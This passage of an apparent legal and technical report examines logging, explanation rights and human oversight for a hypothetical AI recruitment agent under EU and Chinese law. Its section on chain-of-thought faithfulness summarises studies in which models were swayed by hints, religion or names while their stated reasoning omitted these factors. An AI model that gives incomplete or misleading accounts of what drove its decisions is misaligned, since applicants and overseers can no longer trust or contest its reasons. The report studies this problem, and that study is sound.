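Duarte's case shows why this is useful. Shortlane may describe its agent as a tool that supports recruiters, while in practice the agent makes the final decision for everyone who scores below 6. Suppose Duarte replies the next morning that she never left the trade. A recruiter reads her email, assumes the software had good reasons, and does nothing. Even if the ten-entry log were completely accurate, it would not record this second failure, because the agent had already finished.

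*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that help teachers build learning software. A final status of "passed" can hide that an earlier reviewer withheld approval. The paper argues that people need to see how authority and validity change at each handover.

The legal claim is less convincing than the practical one. Article 12 covers what a system can record automatically. If a recruiter overrides a score in Shortlane's dashboard, the system can easily record it. Leaving it out would probably breach Article 12, since frequent overrides are a sign that something is wrong. But the system can't record a conversation between two recruiters in the corridor, so Article 12 doesn't require Shortlane to log it.

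The paper's examples also provide limited support. One is an invented hiring workflow. The other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 because its chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. The customer's screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough to help him win, although the airline might have learned from a fuller log why nobody had corrected the chatbot earlier.

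### Can a compliant log support a legal finding?

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still fail to establish legally relevant facts. The argument concerns yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether a person could have intervened. To answer such a question, a record must include both a label that connects the event to a legal category and the relation between events on which the answer depends.

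Suppose Maasvliet's HR manager withdrew permission G-12 at 02:00, but the harness was still using an old copy of it at 02:14. A basic log would show "letter sent, permission valid" whether or not she had withdrawn it, so nobody could tell from the log alone whether the agent still had authority to send the letter. The log would need to record when the manager granted and withdrew the permission, and when the harness last checked it.

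This reasoning is sound but close to true by definition, because no one can use a log to answer a question if the log lacks the information that determines the answer. Janssen acknowledges that the argument would be trivial if real logs already contained this information. A planned experiment, which has no results yet, would give each of three groups of experts a different log (a basic one, one with links between events, or one with links and legal labels) and compare how well they answer questions.

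Investigators can also use evidence from outside the log. The manager's email to Shortlane could prove that she withdrew the permission, and a staff rota could show that no recruiter was working at 02:14. But such documents may be gone by the time anyone asks for them, which is a good reason to record the most important facts in the log.

The legal labels are less useful than the links, because Shortlane would assign the labels itself and might call the web search "verification" where an authority would call it profiling. It would be better to record what the agent searched for and what it did with the result, and leave the legal category to the authority.

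Yue Zhao offers a more practical approach, which starts with the claim to be checked. Suppose Maasvliet tells applicants that a recruiter reviews every rejection. That is too vague to check, but an auditor could check the claim that a recruiter approved every rejection letter sent from Rotterdam in March before it was sent. The company would also have to specify in advance which records the auditor will rely on, who writes them and how the auditor will decide whether the claim is true.

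If the approval records are complete, one letter without an approval disproves this claim. Confirming it is harder, because the auditor needs a complete list of the letters from a source other than the agent, such as the mail server. If Maasvliet has lost the approval records for one day, the auditor should report that the claim can't be decided for that day's letters, rather than assume that recruiters did or didn't approve them.

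Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act requires outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, but no particular architecture. Shortlane therefore doesn't have to use hash chains, legal labels or the interaction-trace format. An agent that only sorts applications by job number could probably comply with a much shorter log than one that searches the web and rejects applicants.

But this freedom means that Shortlane has to show that its own design makes the agent traceable. It can't defend a poor log by saying that nobody prescribed the missing fields. As a simple test before launch, Shortlane could give the log of a trial rejection to someone who did not build the agent and see whether they can find out what went wrong.

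## Who is owed an explanation, and what must it contain?

Maasvliet's recruiters, Ines Duarte and a regulator would each need a different account of the rejection at 02:14. The recruiters need to know how far they can trust a score of 5.4, while Duarte needs to know why she got it. A regulator mostly wants to know whether the agent works as Shortlane claims. EU law has separate rules for each of them. Chinese law has rules for the applicant and the regulator, but largely leaves the employer to get information from the supplier by contract.

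### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Shortlane must also supply instructions for use. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, these must state how accurate the agent is, what could make it less accurate, and how normal use or foreseeable misuse could endanger people's rights. Like the logging duties, Article 13 applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

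Maasvliet would most need to be warned that the web search can return a page about someone else with the applicant's name, and told how much the score varies when nothing about the applicant changes. If the scores from Shortlane's agent varied as much as Talenteria's did in Privacy International's test, a recruiter who knew this would see that 5.4 is too close to a cut-off of 6 to justify a rejection without a second look.

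Some of the wording in Article 13 is weak. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, and help the deployer interpret that output, only "where applicable". They must cover performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". But the general duty of transparency applies whether or not a system has an explanation feature, so Shortlane couldn't excuse a score that no recruiter can interpret by arguing that its agent has no such feature to describe.

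Duarte can't demand these instructions, since Article 13 benefits only deployers, but she depends on them because Maasvliet can't explain a system to her that it doesn't understand. Article 26(11), which applies from the same date, will require Maasvliet to tell applicants like her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Without that notice, few would know to ask for an explanation.

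For its vacancies in Suzhou, Maasvliet has no general right like the one in Article 13. But the PIPL requires it to assess how automated decisions affect applicants before it starts making them, and it can hardly do this without knowing how the agent scores people. Its purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to provide the Article 13 information for both cities.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

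Duarte's most useful right today comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. It lets her ask Maasvliet, as the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process her data), for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Maasvliet must also tell her what the decision means for her, and it normally has one month to reply.

The right applies at least to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A recital in the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, and Duarte's rejection fits that description well.

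For years lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 22(3) mentions human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. A company could therefore argue that it only had to describe its software in general terms, not explain why a particular person got a particular result.

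*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. The CJEU rejected that argument in February 2025.

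An Austrian federal court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand the score. The score it sent her also indicated very good credit, although the operator had refused her for poor credit.

CK's victory did not get her an explanation. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

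- the personal data that the company had processed;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether its answer was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

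### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The CJEU reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their rights to give their view on it and to contest it. The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch word is about usefulness, for example, while the Spanish one is more about importance. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read but useless would also fall short of the standard.

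The ten-entry log of Duarte's rejection would therefore be a poor answer to her, though an excellent one for an investigator. It records every step, but she would have to work out for herself that entry 3 was the one that mattered.

At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the software is. For a credit profile, the CJEU added that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This kind of answer, often called a counterfactual, is short and gives the person something to act on, but the company chooses which one to give. Maasvliet might truthfully tell Duarte that she would have passed with two more years of experience, without mentioning the web page. The duty to reveal which data it used should prevent that omission. Article 15(1)(g) also gives her a right to any available information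 about the source of data she didn't supply herself.

Maasvliet must explain what was "actually applied", so a plausible account written afterwards isn't enough. The reasons a language model gives for its own output may be only that kind of account.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to give an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

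This doesn't guarantee that the person sees the secret. CK might receive only a summary, while a judge compares it with the real formula. That is still a considerable improvement for her, since the company's first answer contradicted its own decision and she could not check it.

The other woman's data on the web page would give Maasvliet only a weak reason to withhold it, because the page is public and Duarte needs only its address and the sentence about leaving the trade. Shortlane has a better case for keeping its scoring instructions secret, but Maasvliet couldn't use that secrecy to withhold the reasons for the score. Maasvliet should make sure its contract with Shortlane lets it pass on enough information to answer applicants.

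### Article 86 of the AI Act

Suppose another applicant scores 7, and a recruiter reads the agent's ranking and rejects him. Because a person made this decision, the right in the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover the decision, because the article requires only that the deployer took it "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system.

The current text of *Article 86*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, limits who can ask for an explanation. The system must be listed in Annex III and must not be a safety component of critical infrastructure. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device couldn't use Article 86 if the device is high-risk only under the product-safety rules. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the person only has to consider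 the effects harmful, they don't have to prove discrimination before asking for information that might reveal it.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of how it used the AI system in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The first explanation would show whether the recruiter had read the application or only the ranking. The second includes reasons that did not come from the AI system. If the recruiter rejected the applicant because he lived too far away, Maasvliet would have to tell him that, even if the agent never considered his address.

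The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should go further and enable people to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse.

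BEUC bases much of this on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which is reasonable because the AI Act and the GDPR use similar language, and an explanation that nobody can act on would be pointless under either. But Article 86 covers the role of the system and the main elements of one decision. It doesn't clearly require Maasvliet to tell an applicant how Shortlane tested its training data, and it doesn't set a deadline or require an explanation that nobody asked for. If the Commission added these duties through guidelines, it would go further than the text clearly supports, so changing the law would be safer.

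Article 86 has two exceptions. EU or national law may restrict the right to an explanation for certain uses of AI. The article also applies "only to the extent" that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply at all if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. A narrower reading, in which Article 86 still covers whatever the GDPR doesn't, fits the wording better. The difference should rarely matter in practice, because an explanation that covers the data, the reasons and the software's role would satisfy both laws.

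The start date of the right to an explanation is more likely to confuse people. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives it as 2 August 2026. That date is still formally correct, but the right will probably have little effect until the high-risk classification applies in December 2027.

### Borrowers and platform workers

Two EU directives add rights for particular groups. Under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The duty applies even when software doesn't make the decision alone, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence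 In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what such an explanation must contain, because the wording is similar, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must also give them access to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with them. If the platform suspends a courier's account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Article 11 is the most practical of the EU rights to an explanation, because the courier gets the reasons while the decision still matters and can question a person about them.

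Both directives depend on national law. Member states had to apply their credit rules from 20 November 2026, and France, for example, adopted an ordinance to do so in September 2025. The deadline for putting the platform rules into national law was 2 December 2026. If a country is late, a courier there can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but she can still use the GDPR if software alone made the decision. Neither directive helps Duarte, because Maasvliet isn't lending her money or running a platform.

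### The right to an explanation in China

Article 24 of the PIPL requires companies that use personal information for automated decisions to make the decisions transparent and the results fair. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation, and can refuse to accept the decision if it was made solely by automated means. The law scholar Chen Jinglin (2025) treats both the PIPL and the GDPR as sources of a "right to algorithmic explanation".

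Article 24 of the PIPL limits the right to refuse to decisions made solely by automated means, but it doesn't limit the right to an explanation in this way. An applicant whom a recruiter rejected because of a ranking could therefore argue that Article 24 entitles him to an explanation even where the GDPR might not. Maasvliet could reply that the PIPL defines automated decision-making as using a program to analyse or evaluate people and to make decisions, and that a program that only ranks applicants doesn't decide. The applicant's reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the text allows both.

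Article 24 doesn't specify what an explanation must contain or how quickly the company must give it. Under Article 50, a company that refuses a request must give reasons, and the person can then sue.

The 2022 measures on recommendation algorithms also require providers of online services to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms, and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main workings. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the provider must explain this in accordance with the law. These duties would bind Shortlane if it opened a job board in China, but they probably would not bind Maasvliet.

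A case before the Beijing Internet Court gives some idea of what Chinese judges expect. A user named Tang posted a text of about two hundred characters on work and driving lessons. The platform's detection software classified it as unlabelled AI writing, so the platform hid the post and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued.

The Beijing Internet Court, which published the ruling among eight typical AI cases in September 2025, accepted that the platform could use software to check posts. The court would normally expect the user to provide some evidence that they wrote the text, such as a draft. But people don't keep drafts of a spontaneous post, and the platform controlled both the software and the decision. The court therefore expected the platform to provide evidence or a reasonable explanation.

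The platform offered its algorithm filing with the state as evidence, but the court couldn't establish that the filing was related to the dispute. A human reviewer had also checked the post for very obvious human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete its record of the violation. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the ruling stands.

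Tang won on the contract with the platform, and the published summary doesn't mention Article 24. A job applicant usually has no contract with the employer and so couldn't copy Tang's argument directly. Typical cases also don't bind other courts, as China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains. But the court's reasoning would suit Article 24 well, because an employer also controls the software and the decision, and an applicant has even less chance than Tang of proving what happened inside the software.

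The table compares the rights of the person affected.

| Right | Who must explain | Which decisions | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | At least fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Those based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, with such effects | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
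| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform | Those that an automated system takes or supports | National law due by 2 December 2026 |
| PIPL, Article 24 | Company handling the data | Automated ones with a major effect | November 2021 |
| Measures on recommendation algorithms, Article 17 | Online service provider | Uses of algorithms with a major effect on users | March 2022 |

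### Two answers to a rejected applicant

"Your profile did not match our requirements" would not satisfy the GDPR, since it doesn't tell Duarte which data the agent used or how. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, she could demand something like this:

> Dear Ms Duarte, our recruitment software rejected your application. No recruiter looked at it first. The software compared your CV with our criteria for the job and gave you 5.4 out of 10. It rejects everyone who scores below 6. It also used a web page (address below) about an Ines Duarte who left the trade in 2023, without checking whether the page was about you. We scored your CV again without the page and the result was 6.3, so the page may have made the difference. We have closed your application, but we will not use the score for other vacancies. If you think the decision is wrong, you can tell us why and ask a recruiter to reconsider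 it.

The 6.3 is invented, and Maasvliet would have to repeat the scoring several times before relying on such a number. The rest comes from the log and Maasvliet's settings. The letter is short, but Duarte could use it to correct the mistake the same day. It would also satisfy Article 86, because it describes the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

An applicant in Suzhou with the same problem could demand this under Article 24 of the PIPL:

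> Our recruitment software rejected your application because it scored below our cut-off of 6. The software used your CV and a web page that says you left the trade in 2023. If the page is about someone else, please tell us and we will correct our records. You have the right to refuse a decision made by software alone. If you do, a recruiter will decide on your application.

This draft includes more than the text of Article 24 clearly requires. Maasvliet might try to send only the first sentence. The applicant could reply that the Beijing court expected the platform to explain both the result and the basis for it, and that a score alone doesn't reveal the basis. He could also use his separate right to see the personal information that Maasvliet holds about him. Maasvliet has no good reason to write a worse letter in Suzhou, since the same log contains the facts for both letters.

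### The individual's right to know and the state's

Regulators can learn much more than either applicant. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 of the AI Act requires Shortlane to give it everything it needs to check that the agent complies. This includes the technical documentation, which describes things almost entirely missing from Duarte's letter: the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices, what Shortlane designed the system to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter.

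In China, when inspectors ask, providers of public generative AI services must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, the rules for annotating it and how the algorithm works. Companies that provide recommendation algorithms must give inspectors technical and data support. If their services can influence public opinion, they must also file a self-assessment of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Their users see only the algorithm's basic principles.

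The Cyberspace Administration of China receives a file on certain algorithms even if no one has complained, whereas an EU authority usually has to ask for the technical documentation. This lends some support to the popular view that EU law favours the individual's right to know and Chinese law favours the state's.

In Suzhou, Maasvliet's agent probably falls outside both the filing duty and the generative AI measures, so no regulator automatically receives an explanation of how it works. The applicant, however, has had a right to an explanation since 2021. The Beijing platform had filed its algorithm with the state but still lost its case, because the filing didn't explain the decision to the person it affected.

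EU law defines the individual's right in more detail than Chinese law does. The CJEU has ruled on what an explanation must contain and how to handle trade secrets, and its interpretation binds courts in every member state. An applicant in Suzhou would first have to persuade a judge of what "explanation" means. But the EU right can be slow to enforce. CK won her case in 2019, and more than five years later she was still waiting for a court to decide what the company had to tell her.

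## Can an agent built on a language model explain its decisions?

An agent built on a language model can't reliably explain its decisions on its own. The model will generate a fluent reason for almost any output, but that reason may omit the factor that determined the output. Maasvliet owes Ines Duarte an account of what the software did with her data, so it has to check any explanation the model writes against other evidence.

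People use "explanation" to mean three things. The first is the reasoning text, called a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. For Duarte, it might have included "the candidate appears to have left the trade". The second is an account the model writes after it has answered, for example when a recruiter asks why she got 5.4. The third is an outside analysis, in which someone changes the input and measures how the output changes, without relying on the model's own words.

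### Does the reasoning text show what drove the answer?

To test whether a model's reasoning text reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually give it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test on two models that are now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had switched, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

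In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, including DeepSeek R1 and several newer ones, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who sees only the answer, such as a job applicant, would usually not learn about the hint.

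These percentages are rough. In another paper, Young (2026) had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 reasoning texts, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Dhoot tested 11 models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with simple hints that gave the answer away and complex ones that the model had to work out by arithmetic. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints it was at most 5 points, and models that used such a hint generally wrote out the calculation. This is a problem for Duarte, because the model can use a sentence about leaving the trade without any calculation, as it can a simple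 hint, so its reasoning text might well not mention the sentence.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for recruitment. The researchers had seven models decide whether to interview applicants, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. Some attributes shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, although these attributes rarely appeared in the models' reasoning text. For example, several models favoured women or applicants with names common among Black Americans.

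In a similar test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

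Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning text that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything a model computes. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests. An alternative test is to remove reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing steps changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, but the steps of most general-purpose models had little effect on their answers.

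So reasoning text can be useful evidence, especially on hard problems. But text that doesn't mention the web page is missing the fact Duarte most needs, whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful.

### What suppliers let companies keep

Shortlane may never see the full reasoning text. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting returns it for Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to ask for it. The response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers can store and send back to continue a conversation but can't read. If developers instead ask a model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, several models may refuse.

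OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it hosts, but developers who run its downloadable gpt-oss models can get the raw text, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

If Corvane also provides only summaries, Shortlane should switch them on before launch, because it probably can't get one after a decision has been made. It could then keep the prompt, the summary, the tool calls and the output, and pass them to Maasvliet. But if the summary didn't mention the web page, an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the page, used it without writing about it, or written about it in a sentence that the summary left out.

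### Accounts written afterwards

A language model keeps nothing between calls. If a recruiter asks it the next morning to explain a decision, it has to work from whatever record the recruiter gives it, much as an outsider would. Such explanations still contain some information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11–37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from different models that had reached the same decision.

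But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

A true explanation can still be misleading if it leaves out a reason. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and already owns a home, and either is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets when it explained the refusal. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would refuse it again. The strongest models did much better. In 92–99% of cases where a refusal had several reasons, they mentioned enough for the applicant to change the outcome.

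Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. Maasvliet can do this for its cut-off of 6, which is an ordinary rule in the software, but not for the score of 5.4, because that came from a language model rather than a written formula.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages the change each part makes to the output when the parts are added in every possible order.

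Suppose the scoring sub-agent gives 5.0 to an application with no information, 6.3 to Duarte's CV alone, 4.3 to the web page alone and 5.4 to both together. The page lowers the score by 0.7 if it is added first and by 0.9 if it is added after the CV, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.8. The CV raises the score by 1.3 if it is added first and by 1.1 if it is added after the page, so its SHAP value is +1.2. Adding both values to the starting score gives the final score, 5.0 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 5.4.

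A language model's scores vary, so Shortlane would have to average many runs for each combination. Ten parts make 1,024 combinations, although software can estimate the values from a sample of them.

An agent's many steps are a bigger problem for explanation. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *From Features to Actions* that attributions were fairly stable for a simple program that classified job adverts. For agents that handled airline bookings, attribution could show which kinds of mistake tended to go with failure across all the runs, but not what had gone wrong in a particular run.

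The logs were more useful for this. They showed, for example, that the agent was 2.7 times as likely to lose track of the state of the task in failed runs as in successful ones. The test covered only 50 booking tasks, and a language model judged the logs. Even so, SHAP would have the same limitation in Duarte's case. It could show that the page lowered her score, but the log would be needed to show that the agent never checked whose page it was.

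### Counterfactual testing

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program. The program produced random numbers from two values named "max" and "min", but the results could be higher than "max". The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably misled it.

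A whole investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about $1–2, so an employer can hardly claim that testing a disputed rejection is too expensive.

These tests must be repeated because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, both a model's answer and its explanation can vary between runs on identical input. If Shortlane ran each version of a CV only once and got different results, the change to the CV might not be the cause.

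### Forty runs of the recruitment agent

Suppose Duarte complains and Maasvliet asks Shortlane to test the rejection. The figures here are invented. Shortlane makes a copy of the agent that can't send letters. It restores the model version, instructions and memory from the log, and resets the memory to that logged state before every run. It runs the copy 20 times on the original CV and 20 times on the same CV with a different name.

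| Version | Rejected | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 18 | 2 |
| Same CV, different name | 5 | 15 |

The rejection rate falls from 90% to 25%. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. But with only 20 runs of each version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80 percentage points.

The test shows that the name matters for this CV, but not why, because a different name also changes what the web search returns. The cause could be the page about the other Ines Duarte or something the model associates with the name itself, such as gender or nationality. To find out, Shortlane could keep Duarte's name and give the agent an empty search result. If the rejection rate again fell to about 25%, the page would be the likely cause. Shortlane could also start each run at the fourth entry of the log,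 where the sub-agent receives the CV and the page. This would test the scoring without the variation from earlier steps, but it would not show how often the agent finds the wrong page.

The test gives only a probability that the name caused the 02:14 rejection. The agent also rejects 5 of 20 applications under the other name. If these rates are exact, the name caused at least 13 of every 18 rejections under Duarte's name, but the test can't show whether the one at 02:14 was among them. The two runs that did not end in rejection also show that she might have got an interview by luck with the same CV and the same page.

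The test's reliability also depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. If Corvane has retired the model version or someone has edited the web page, and Shortlane has no saved copy, the forty runs test a slightly different agent from the one that rejected her.

The results for one CV can't show whether the agent discriminates against a group. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history and qualifications but different names, pronouns and other cues to gender and ethnicity. Five older models estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in every comparison, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but for an individual CV the difference could go either way. Shortlane therefore needs to test the agent on many applications to detect discrimination, and on Duarte's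 own application to answer her.

### Is this enough for the law?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. Neither Article 86 of the AI Act nor Article 24 of the PIPL mentions a model's inner workings.

There is a good case that Maasvliet can meet this standard without access to those workings. The log records the procedure and the data, Maasvliet knows its own criteria, and a counterfactual test shows which data affected the decision. The CJEU didn't require disclosure of the formula even for a credit score calculated with one. Human recruiters also give reasons for their decisions without an examination of their brain activity. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* similarly argues that the law should focus on whether AI decisions are justifiable.

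Access to a model's internal activity might not help much at present. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read this activity. None made a second model better at predicting how changes to the prompt would affect the first model's behaviour.

The opposing argument relies on the word "actually". Maasvliet knows which criteria it gave the model, but not whether the model applied others. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a bank could have truthfully listed the applicant's data and its lending criteria without discovering that religion had changed the decision. A counterfactual test would have revealed this only if someone had thought to test for religion. A reliable way to read the model's workings could reveal a factor that nobody suspected.

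The first case is stronger for now, provided the company tests how the data influenced the score and doesn't just pass on what the model wrote. A court is unlikely to demand an internal analysis that current tools can't reliably provide. But it could reasonably reject a letter that lists the official criteria if nobody has checked whether those criteria determined the score.

Maasvliet also needs to know the limits of any explanation method that Shortlane supplies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documenting such methods, which could help providers meet Article 13.

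Shortlane could avoid part of the problem by separating extraction from scoring, as in the bank system that Punzi and colleagues described. If Shortlane used the language model only to extract facts and calculated the score with a published formula, Maasvliet could explain exactly how the facts led to 5.4. The model might still get a fact wrong, but Duarte could check the list herself and would notice if it incorrectly showed that she had left the trade.

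## What human oversight does the law require?

The AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk AI system. With one exception, it does not require anyone to approve what the system does. The GDPR goes further by generally forbidding companies to let software alone make decisions that seriously affect people. In China, the Agent Opinions would give users the final say over an agent's actions, but they are policy rather than law. China sets stricter limits in a few fields, such as medicine.

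### What the provider must build

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows.

Oversight must match the system's risks, its context of use and its level of autonomy. The more a high-risk system does on its own, the stronger the oversight it needs, though autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk. Shortlane therefore has to provide stronger oversight for an agent that sends rejections than for one that only recommends them.

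Shortlane can build oversight measures into the agent, such as an approval gate, or specify measures for Maasvliet to carry out, such as checking a sample of rejections every day, or do both. Leaving most of the work to customers is cheaper for Shortlane, but some measures, such as a stop button, have to be in the product because Maasvliet can't add them to software it doesn't control.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

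- **Understand and monitor it.** They must know what the agent can and can't do, and be able to notice when something goes wrong. Maasvliet's dashboard, which only counts applications and interviews, would not be enough.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act mentions it particularly for systems that give people recommendations.
- **Interpret the output.** A recruiter should know, for instance, whether 5.4 and 6.1 are really different scores.
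- **Override it.** In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the agent, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- **Stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a machine that only has to stop moving. If a recruiter pressed stop just after the model had drafted Ines Duarte's rejection, the harness should cancel the letter, leave her application open and stop the scoring sub-agent. If the button stopped only the orchestrator, a letter already in the mail queue would still go out.

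The exception is in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification. If such a system matches a face in a crowd to a name in a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could have the worst consequences.

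### What the deployer must do

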